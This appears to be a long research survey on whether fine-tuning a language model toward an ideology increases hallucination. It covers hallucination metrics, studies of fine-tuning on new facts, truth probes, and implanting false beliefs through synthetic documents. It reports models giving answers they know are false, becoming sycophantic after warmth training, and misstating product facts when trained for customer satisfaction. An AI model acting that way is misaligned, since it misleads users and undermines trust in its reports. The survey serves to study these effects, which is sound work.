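| Wrong answers among all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 50% |
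| Wrong answers among attempted questions | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 43% | 56% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 50% | 83% |
| Right minus wrong, from −100 to 100 | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 10 | −10 |

A company could truthfully say that tuning had left accuracy unchanged even though the model now gave two-thirds more false answers. The model may have started guessing on 200 questions where it used to admit that it didn't know, without having forgotten anything. Real models differ in the same way. When Jackson and colleagues tested Grok 4 and GPT-5, both got 39% of the questions right. But among the questions they didn't get right, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 did so 81% of the time.

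Jackson and colleagues call that last measure the hallucination rate (their formula also has a category for partly correct answers, which the table leaves out). It describes what a model does when it lacks the correct answer, but it can mislead when comparing versions. Suppose that after tuning, the original model can no longer answer 100 questions it used to get right, and abstains on all of them. It now has 300 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 400 abstentions. Its hallucination rate falls from 50% to 43%, which counts as an improvement even though the model gives fewer right answers and just as many wrong ones.

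The rate among attempted questions has the opposite weakness. In the same example it rises from 43% to 50%, even though the number of wrong answers stays at 300, because the model gives fewer right answers. Wrong answers as a share of all questions stay at 30%. That share is the safest figure for comparing versions of one model, because the tester sets the total number of questions and the model's behaviour can't change it. It still doesn't fully describe the results, so a study ought to publish all three counts.

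A single combined score hides more. The right-minus-wrong measure in the table is the Omniscience Index, which Jackson and colleagues use to rank models. A model that refused every question would score zero, enough to rank fourth among the 36 models they tested.

### Comparing two versions question by question

Every version answers the same questions, so a researcher can compare them question by question instead of only by their totals. Suppose another tuned version abstains on the same questions as the original but gets 380 right instead of 400. The totals differ by only 20, even though 60 answers went from right to wrong and 40 went from wrong to right. The result stayed the same on the other 900 questions.

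McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. If tuning had no real effect on accuracy and just reshuffled the model's answers a little, a change should be as likely to go one way as the other, and one would expect about 50 of each. With b answers changing from right to wrong and c changing from wrong to right, the statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 40)² ÷ 100 = 4

which gives a p-value of about 0.046. In other words, if tuning had no effect on accuracy, a difference at least this lopsided would turn up in about one comparison out of 22. Someone who ignored the pairing and compared 400 out of 1,000 with 380 out of 1,000, as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions, would get a p-value of about 0.36 and probably conclude that nothing had happened.

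The result is still borderline. The usual approximation gives a p-value below the conventional 0.05 limit, but an exact calculation gives about 0.057. The test also doesn't show why the answers changed, so judging the effect of ideology requires a comparison with a control fine-tune.

The test works for wrong answers as well as right ones. In the table's example, accuracy doesn't change, so a test on right answers alone would probably find no difference. If the extra wrong answers all replaced abstentions, then 200 questions changed from "not wrong" to "wrong" and none changed back. The statistic would be 200, far too large to be explained by chance.

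### Checking that the politics moved

A study of ideological tuning also has to show that the tuning changed the model's ideology. Researchers often do this with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". The answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

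Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. Across the four models, four tasks and the test's two axes, each kind of data could shift a score in 32 cases. By their figures, the political data shifted it significantly in 24 cases and the neutral data in 26. A second questionnaire, 8 Values, gave a similar result.

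Kamal and colleagues doubt that the questionnaires measure a model's political views at all, because a person doesn't become more authoritarian by learning to summarise scientific papers. That may go too far. They picked the political datasets for their subject matter, not to push one ideology, so the study doesn't show that deliberately partisan training has the same effect as neutral training. It does show that a shift on the Political Compass is weak evidence of an ideological change, because almost any fine-tuning can produce such a shift.

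The scores also depend on how the questions are asked. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. The instructions, the language and the answer format all had a large influence on a model's scores, as did letting it reason in writing before it picked an option.

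They also warn that a score near the centre need not mean that a model is moderate, because random answers average out to the centre too. This could mislead a study of right-wing tuning. Most of the models that Debevc and colleagues tested started left of centre, so training that merely scrambled such a model's answers would look like a shift to the right on the questionnaire. If the training also made the model less accurate, the study would wrongly attribute its hallucinations to the shift in ideology rather than to damage from the training.

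A more convincing check would ask the models political questions in many wordings, allow free-form answers, and include subjects that the training examples never mentioned. The left-tuned and right-tuned versions should differ from the control in opposite directions, and each should express much the same position when asked again.

### A sound design, step by step

The comparison that would isolate the effect of ideology isn't especially complicated, but it has a lot of parts.

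1. Choose an original model and write two lists of factual questions, one political and one non-political, before any training. The political list should contain facts that people on both sides accept, including some that embarrass the left and some that embarrass the right. Otherwise, a version could look inaccurate simply because the questions all went against its side.

2. Find out what the original model knows. Ask each question perhaps ten times in different wordings, and treat it as a known fact only if the model gets it right at least nine times. Then ask the original model again to set the baseline. Some of its earlier successes will have been lucky, and without a second round, those facts would look as though tuning had erased them. Keep the questions that it couldn't answer in a separate group, since they show whether a tuned version guesses more.

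3. Prepare matched training data. The left and right sets should answer the same prompts, at the same length and in the same style, and should cite equally sound facts, so that only the slant differs. The control fine-tune gets neutral material with the same number of examples and the same format. If the right-wing set came from a message board and the left-wing set from a university press, any difference in accuracy might reflect the quality of the writing.

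4. Train each version several times with different random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, and changing it can produce a slightly different model. Five seeds for each of the three versions would mean 15 fine-tuned models. Kamal and colleagues trained three copies of each model on one dataset and found that their questionnaire scores hardly differed, which is encouraging, but factual errors may be less stable than that. McNemar's test can't help here, because it compares two particular models and doesn't show whether another training run would have turned out the same way.

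5. Verify the ideological change against the control, as described above. A version that hasn't moved can't provide evidence about ideology either way.

6. Ask every version the same questions with the same settings, and record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for political questions, non-political questions and known facts. Add a grounded test and some long answers, because damage to one kind of answer may not appear in another.

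7. Check the grader. It shouldn't know which version wrote an answer, though the wording will often give that away. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves and disagreed with the grading model on only two. Haas and colleagues found that it became less consistent when a response hedged or challenged the question. A partisan model may well do this more than its control does, for example by giving the official unemployment figure and adding that nobody should trust it.

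8. Compare each ideological version with the control on each list, looking at the spread across seeds as well as the average.

Political bias in the grader needs a separate check. Cheng and colleagues graded closed-book answers with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared its grades with those of a panel that also included OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The models ranked in the same order both times. This is some reassurance that Google's grader doesn't favour Google's models, but the comparison didn't test for political lean and would have missed any lean that all three graders shared. A direct test would use pairs of answers with the same factual error, one in a left-wing voice and one in a right-wing voice, to see whether the grader catches the error equally often in both. People from both parties could then grade a sample of the real answers to confirm the result.

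The last step can be as simple as subtracting the control's error rate from the ideological version's. If the left-tuned version and the control both get 30% of political questions wrong, and the original model only 20%, then fine-tuning raised the error rate and the ideology did not raise it further.

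## Whether fine-tuning itself makes a model invent facts

Fine-tuning can make a model get facts wrong even when none of the training data is political. The clearest experiments use questions such as where a town is or who founded a company. In these experiments, training a model on facts it already knows does little harm, but training it on unfamiliar facts makes it give wrong answers about some facts it knew before. Ideological training data could therefore raise a model's error rate just by containing unfamiliar facts, whichever side they favour.

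### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Benedict is a small community in Hubbard County, Minnesota. If a model has never learned this, training it to answer "Hubbard County" might teach it the fact, but might also teach it to name a plausible place whenever it doesn't know the answer. Several researchers had suspected that fine-tuning teaches models to guess this way. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

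The researchers first had to find out what their model, a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, knew before fine-tuning. They asked it each question ten times, each time after a different set of four example questions and answers, because the choice of examples affects the reply. Each time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more drawn partly at random, for 170 answers per question.

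| Category | Most probable answer | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some random draws are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right, and no random draw is either | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

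They then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on 6,142 question-answer pairs, and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. Training ran for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions were about other people and places, so a model could answer them only from what it knew before fine-tuning.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts in its training data but few of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, its accuracy fell. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

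accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If unknown facts make up a tenth of the training set, learning them all lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

The damage was much worse in a copy of the model trained only on unknown facts. It got 95.6% of the highly known test questions right at its peak, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. A copy trained only on maybe-known facts barely changed on the same questions, going from 98.4% to 97.5%.

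Stopping training at the peak avoided nearly all the harm. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference when training stopped there, though it helped when training ran to the end. But a trainer can find the peak only by testing the model on facts during training. Someone tuning a model toward an ideology would more naturally stop when its politics had moved far enough, which could be before or after the peak.

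Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". A model trained on half known and half unknown facts with the original answers responded to every test question and, at its most accurate, got 57% wrong. With the replacements, the model abstained on many questions. Wrong answers fell to about 22% of all questions, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Further training raised wrong answers to 61% with the original answers but left them at about 21% with the replacements. Training on unfamiliar questions can therefore reduce hallucination if it teaches the model to abstain.

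Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds that were. For example, training on where places are could increase errors about who founded companies. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on its existing knowledge. They tested only one model and only short answers, so the exact figures may not apply to other models or longer answers.

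### Whether the new facts are to blame

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeated the experiment on three open models and added a comparison. In the main tests, one copy of Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) trained on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, while another trained on only the known facts. Both were tested on a separate set of highly known facts.

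The copy whose training included new facts peaked at 93% on this test, then fell to 78% as it learned those facts. The copy trained only on known facts finished at 95.8%. The same happened with two larger models, which scored about 85% with new facts and 95–97% without. On this evidence, fine-tuning by itself causes almost no loss of accuracy on facts that a model knows well.

Fine-tuning reduced accuracy more on facts the model knew less well. When the training included new facts, accuracy on maybe-known questions fell from about 64% to 43%. Training only on known facts preserved most of that accuracy, but accuracy on weakly known facts fell from roughly 16% to below 5%. The researchers suggest that training a model to recall easy facts makes it less likely to recall harder ones. A test that covers only well-known facts may therefore miss some of the harm done by fine-tuning on facts the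 model already knows.

### Three explanations

The paper's central claim is that these errors are a by-product of damage to older knowledge. It considers three explanations for how new facts cause that damage, and more than one could be true.

1. Limited capacity: the model has room for only so many facts, so new ones push out old ones. Losses should then depend on how many facts it learns.
2. Copied behaviour: the training rewards an answer every time, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. Any unknown fact should then do about the same harm.
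3. Local interference: learning a new fact disturbs the stored facts most similar to it. Losses should then depend on resemblance.

To separate these explanations, the researchers compared invented places whose names combine parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, with invented places named by random codes. The models learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic, but it never fell by more than 4 with the codes. These results count against a simple capacity limit, because a million coded places should take up as much space as a million named ones. They also count against a general habit of guessing, because the training rewarded answers equally in both cases.

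The researchers then made partly realistic names by replacing one or two parts of a name with pieces of code. Before any training, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities (1 would be a perfect match). They then trained the model on 10,000 new places with each kind of name.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
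|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The paper also offers a mathematical account of the result. It treats the model's memory as a store that links a representation of each subject, such as Milan, to its answer, Italy. Training on a new fact changes the scores of the possible answers for an old subject in proportion to the overlap between the two subjects' representations. After many new facts, the chance of losing an old one rises as this quantity falls:

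m ÷ (η√(S/d)), where S = M × (average squared overlap)

In this formula, m is the right answer's lead over the next-best answer before training, η is the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights), d is the number of dimensions in a representation, and M is the number of new facts. Because the overlap is squared, doubling it has the same effect as learning four times as many facts. The formula also fits the finding that weaker knowledge suffers more, since weaker knowledge has a smaller m. But it relies on simplifying assumptions, and the researchers use it only to predict which cases will be worse, not by how much.

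Local interference is the best supported of the three explanations, though the tests don't completely rule out copied behaviour. A model that learned to guess only when a name looks like a place would produce a similar pattern. The invented-place tests also used only one question, which country a place is in, and they don't directly explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw errors spread from locations to founders.

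### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If new facts disturb old ones, a trainer can either limit the disturbance or keep the new facts out. Self-distillation limits the disturbance by penalising the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy called the teacher. They then continued training on known and new facts with this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

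L = L_task + λ·L_distill

L_task is the ordinary loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. L_distill measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much that counts. The second term is

L_distill = average over word positions of τ² · KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ current model's probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and becomes large when the current model gives little probability to words the teacher favoured. The temperature, τ, divides the models' raw scores before they become probabilities. A τ below 1 concentrates the comparison on the teacher's most likely words, and multiplying by τ² keeps the penalty's effect roughly the same size when τ changes. The main experiments used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

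The other approach is to freeze some of the weights, leaving them unchanged during training. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers taught the model how to answer the questions but almost none of the new facts.

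| Training on known and new facts | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With self-distillation, accuracy on the old facts falls about 2 points from its peak of about 93%, compared with 15 points without it. Freezing the feed-forward layers protects the old facts slightly better, but only because the model learns hardly any new ones. An appendix reports that training all of the attention layers can still teach the model enough new facts to cause forgetting, and that a trainer may have to restrict changes to one part of those layers. That is hard to reconcile with the figures above, so freezing only the feed-forward layers may not work for every model.

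Low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, helped much less. At best, the tuned model got 83.4% of the old facts right. Freezing the original weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its knowledge.

### Ordinary training data

Because most fine-tuning data doesn't consist of thousands of isolated facts, the same researchers also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. With ordinary training, accuracy on known facts rose from about 82% to 86.9% partway through, then fell to 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 below the starting point. Accuracy ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had just 229 questions, so the 2.6-point drop amounts to about six answers, too few to settle how much harm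 routine fine-tuning does.

Long answers give a model more chances to invent things. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used 3,468 opening questions and answers from a collection written by volunteers. They divided each answer into claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B, another small model, could recall the factual ones. It failed on about a fifth of them, even though this was general-purpose training data. They then had another model rewrite the answers without the claims Qwen3-4B couldn't recall, and compared fine-tuning on the rewritten answers with fine-tuning on the originals.

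When asked for 500 biographies, the model tuned on the original answers had 36.0% of its claims supported by Wikipedia, compared with 56.2% for the model tuned on the rewritten answers. Part of the improvement came from refusing more requests (252 instead of 4), and the second model made only half as many supported claims. A milder method removed claims the model gave a low probability from the training answers. It raised the supported share to 45.1% with 3 refusals and almost no loss of supported claims, while unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 6,100. This is better evidence that unfamiliar claims in the training data cause hallucinations, because the model wasn't just refusing more often.

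Models tuned on science are a closer parallel to ideological ones, because their makers train them heavily on one kind of material. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared seven such models with the general models they came from. In their benchmark, SciFactCheck, a model writes a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 topics, followed by references. When the claims in each paragraph were checked against a survey article or encyclopedia entry on the topic, the median score was 0.632 for the science models and 0.667 for the general ones (1 is best). The science models also scored lower when claims were checked against web searches.

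These differences are small and vary a lot between models. On the first score, the two SciTulu models were about level with their originals, while the four science models built on Qwen dropped by 0.05 to 0.07. The results for references were more consistent, with all seven science models getting a lower average score for citing publications that exist.

The science models also used slightly more assertive language, with the median rising from 4.84 to 4.87 on a six-point scale. As a group, they assigned lower probabilities to their own words than the original models did, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues interpret as confident language hiding uncertainty. But three of the seven assigned higher probabilities, so the pattern isn't general.

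The automatic scores are weak evidence on their own. The score based on reference articles agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the web-based score did only modestly better. The judges often disagreed with one another too. The science models differed in their training methods and data, and none had a matching version tuned on non-scientific text. The study shows that training on a subject doesn't reliably make a model more accurate about it, but it can't show whether new facts caused the decline.

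### What this predicts for ideological training

Ideological training data about the minimum wage could include three kinds of statements. The statement that Congress ought to raise the wage is an opinion. A record of how an obscure state legislator voted on the issue is true but probably new to the model. The claim that the CBO expected no job losses contradicts a fact the model may already have learned.

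Training on opinions alone should do little harm to well-known facts. The nearest evidence is that models trained only on facts they already knew kept at least 95% of their other well-known facts. Applying this to opinions is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments trained a model only on opinions. Becker and colleagues treat subjective statements as needing no stored knowledge and leave them in the training data, but they don't test their effect separately. Few political texts contain only opinions, however. If a fifth of the factual claims in general-purpose answers are new to a small model, the share may well be higher in partisan answers full of names and statistics.

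The prediction is best supported for facts that are true but unfamiliar to the model. A model trained on them long enough to learn them should start to get some facts it already knew wrong, mostly about similar people and places. This applies even though the new facts are true, because the unknown facts in the original experiments were true as well. Which party the facts help shouldn't matter either. The prediction does extrapolate from experiments with thousands of facts about subjects like towns and founders to training on politicians and policies, where a few hundred examples can be enough to shift a model's politics. Fewer facts should cause fewer errors, but political examples often concern the same few people and institutions, and this greater overlap could offset some of the reduction.

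The left-wing, right-wing and neutral training sets therefore need to match in length and style and contain similar shares of facts that the original model doesn't know. Suppose the left-wing set describes little-known labour disputes and the right-wing one repeats famous speeches. The left-tuned model might then make more errors because more of its material was new, and a careless researcher would attribute them to left-wing politics.

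The experiments provide the least evidence about claims that contradict what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues left such claims out because teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London would change an existing fact instead of adding a new one. The invented places didn't contradict anything either, since they don't exist. The interference formula suggests that the contradicted fact would suffer most, because a subject overlaps most with itself, followed by similar facts. That is an extrapolation from a simplified model, and experiments that train models on deliberate falsehoods are a more direct test.

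Self-distillation might also work poorly here, because it would penalise the model for moving away from the teacher's answer, which is still the true one. The setting that best protects the model's knowledge could therefore also stop it from learning the party line.

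## Whether a tuned model loses the facts or stops reporting them

In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment to the state constitution. Suppose a model reliably gives this result until someone fine-tunes it on false reports of the vote, and then it says the amendment passed. To find out whether the model has lost the fact or only stopped reporting it, researchers look for traces of the right answer in its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), or challenge its answer to see whether it goes back to the right one.

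### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. To build one, a researcher gives the model true statements, such as "Ajmer is in India", and false ones, such as "41 is smaller than 40", records the activations from one layer, and looks for a consistent difference between the two sets of activations.

The simplest kind, the mass-mean probe, subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The result is a vector w, and the probe's score for a new statement is

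p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the new statement's activations, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and σ turns w · x into a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). For a new statement with activations (2.5, 4), x is (0.5, 3), so w · x is 1 and p is about 0.73. The second activation has no effect because its average was the same for true and false statements.

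A probe that works on subjects outside its training examples is good evidence that the activations contain information about truth. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers. The probe may also rely on something that usually accompanies truth. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that one of their probes partly responded to how normal a statement seemed.

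It is also unclear what it means for a model to believe something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may be playing a role or may treat a claim as true in one context and false in another. A probe's score in one context can't rule out either possibility.

### Training a model on false facts

Slocum and colleagues studied how deeply a model can be made to believe a false claim. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which starts with a detailed description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then writes documents from that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

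They did this for 24 false claims, ranging from plausible to absurd. For comparison, they tried to convince the original model with a system prompt, using the most effective of 20 that Claude wrote for each claim.

In most cases, the trained models both repeated the false claim and used it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might use the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The prompted models did this too but often gave up the claim when challenged, while the trained models usually kept it. The challenges included a four-turn argument with another model and an instruction to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught".

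Letting a model reason for longer didn't help much either. In one response, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained on the false baking advice, gave 350°F as the common advice but still answered 450°F. The training changed the model's answer without removing all trace of the old one, so describing the fact as either lost or withheld may be too simple.

Models dropped the most absurd claims more easily. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law, instead of the inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the false law, it could identify the law as an error, so it clearly still had the correct physics.

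The ordinary truth probes scored most of the false claims as true in the tuned models, and the facts they replaced as false. The probes gave much the same result for the prompted models, which must still have had the facts because a prompt doesn't change the weights. This result therefore can't show on its own that a tuned model has lost the facts.

The researchers also built a stricter probe. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they hadn't trained it on. They fitted the probe to 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one they left out. If a false claim passed, the probe had found no difference between it and real knowledge.

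| Kind of false claim | Example | False claims the probe caught |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | None |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 2 of 5 |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | All |
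| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | All |

The earlier events are the most useful for this question. A model has no knowledge to ignore about an event that happened after its training text ends, but it may well have read about Johnson's move to LIV. In three of the five earlier cases, the probe couldn't distinguish the false version from real knowledge. Even when it could, the model may still have believed the false version, because the probe may have picked up on the synthetic documents using more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

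The Kansas vote is one of five false facts in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which uses the same method. A single false election result is much narrower than an ideology, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated facts rather than connected systems of belief or values.

False beliefs usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference, so text from a party's supporters might change a model's factual beliefs about as easily as text from an encyclopedia. Political fine-tuning can shift a model's opinions with only a few hundred examples, but a dataset that small, with each false claim appearing only a few times, would probably not implant any of the claims this deeply.

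*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that falls between training and prompting. It fine-tunes a model on documents that each follow a list of supposed facts, so that the model learns to accept whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs didn't hold up against repeated push-back. They held up better in comparison models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact.

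### What happens to unrelated facts

The evidence is much weaker on whether training a model on one falsehood damages its other knowledge. If it does, a few false claims about politics could make the model less accurate about everything.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, reports a small experiment on two Llama 3 models. It used a mass-mean probe to score 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The larger model, with eight billion weights, gave these average scores:

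| Training material | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Arithmetic whose answers depend on location | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Conversations about booking flights | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Genuine maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The post concludes that training on false facts makes a model worse at tracking the truth in general. But training on genuine maths problems lowered the score for true statements by more than training on false baking advice did, so the unfamiliar type of material may have caused some or all of the change. The models also still scored true statements far above false ones, so they may not have given more wrong answers.

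False training can also make a model bring up a subject where it doesn't belong. One of the false claims Slocum and colleagues used in training was about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When they left out the ordinary web pages and other safeguards, the model sometimes mentioned the drug when answering only distantly related questions. A model trained on one political falsehood could likewise make more false statements by raising the subject more often.

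*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) shows why these experiments need a control trained on true material. It trained Llama and Gemma models on false or true information about national capitals, then asked them to choose which of two groups contained a country's capital. The falsely trained Llama gave an invalid response to 648 of 768 prompts, and the truthfully trained Llama did even worse, repeating the same passage of background text every time. Without that control, the failures would have looked like severe damage from misinformation. The truthfully trained Llama had answered all 12 main factual questions correctly, so it still had the facts but could no longer do the task. The likely cause was too much training on a small amount of repetitive text.

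### Models that know the answer and give another

The clearest examples of withheld knowledge come from models given a reason to answer wrongly. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), researchers asked a Llama model 100 questions under three instructions to lie, and it gave clearly false answers 68.4% of the time. They then edited some of its weights, without further training or use of the test questions. After the edit, the same instructions produced false answers 8.3% of the time, and correct answers rose from 32% to 92%.

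The edit couldn't have taught the model those answers, so it must have had them all along. An equally large edit to randomly chosen weights barely helped, leaving false answers at 66.5%. A prompt telling the model to be honest lowered the rate only to 55.7%. A researcher who had tried only that prompt might have concluded that the model didn't know most of the answers.

Training can have a similar effect without any instruction to lie. In their simulated shop, Liang and colleagues also measured how closely a model's claims about a product followed the information it had received. Their measure, Cramér's V, runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one), and it fell from 0.575 before the model was trained for customer satisfaction to 0.269 afterwards. The model's internal beliefs, which they estimated with multiple-choice questions, did not become similarly detached from the facts.

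Partisan training could work the same way if it rewarded answers that pleased a party's supporters. But the shop assistant model is given the relevant facts, while a model answering a political question from memory has to recall them, and training could also impair that recall.

### Errors that come with a persona

Ideological fine-tuning often teaches a model to talk like a certain kind of person as well as to repeat certain claims. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on liberal or conservative conversations affected how a model behaved on a separate task about gender bias. Training on documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis as facts changed the model's sentiment on closely related questions, but not its behaviour on other tasks. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that models did use implanted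 facts when carrying out tasks. If training on a persona does affect more tasks than training on a set of facts, it could also cause errors on more tasks.

The best test of that idea involves friendliness rather than politics. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten conversations. After this training, the models gave more wrong answers on all four tests.

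| Test | Subject | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the model and the test, so these are substantial increases. The warm models did particularly badly when a user suggested a wrong answer, with an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. They also did worse when a user sounded sad.

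To find out why the warm models made more errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models ended up between 3 points less accurate and 13 points more accurate than the originals, so fine-tuning on this material didn't cause the extra errors by itself. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but allowing for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

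Most of the drop in accuracy probably came from models failing to report facts they still had. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on school-level arithmetic, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on MMLU and may have lost some knowledge. The researchers also used a system prompt to make three of the original models warmer. The effect was weaker and less consistent, but the prompt could still lower accuracy by as much as 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The prompt didn't change the weights, so it couldn't have erased any facts.

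These results show that a change of persona can cause errors in medicine and trivia even when the training answers are supposed to contain no new mistakes. That makes it more plausible that ideological tuning reduces accuracy in general. But training models to be cold did little or no harm, and a partisan persona may be more like a cold one. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth causes errors because people often soften the truth to avoid upsetting someone. A blunt conservative or socialist persona might be less likely to agree with a mistaken user, though it could still pick up false claims that conservatives or socialists tend to make.

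Betley and colleagues reported in Nature in 2026 that narrow training on material such as insecure computer code could make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced the same effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial material, then tested the model's honesty with the MASK benchmark. MASK records what a model says is true in a neutral setting, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure.

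The model's honesty score on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. MASK compares a model's statements with its own beliefs, so the drop is evidence that the model was withholding what it believed, not that it had forgotten it. Two methods of steering its activations toward honesty raised the score to 74.6% and 79.4%. Both are well above the original score, so the steering did more than undo the effects of the training. Testing a version trained on sound financial material would help show how much of the drop came from the bad advice.

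### Refusals and factual accuracy

Critics of "woke" models often suspect that training a model to refuse offensive requests also makes it less truthful. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, looked for a connection inside Llama-3-8B. The researchers, most of them at Deakin University in Australia, turned off the model's attention heads one at a time and measured how this changed the probability of a right answer and a wrong one. For each head, they calculated

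C = (drop in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (drop in log-probability of the right answer)

A positive C means the head favours the wrong answer. The same method identified the heads that favour refusing a harmful request, and a notable number of heads favoured both wrong answers and refusal. Pushing the model toward true answers also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

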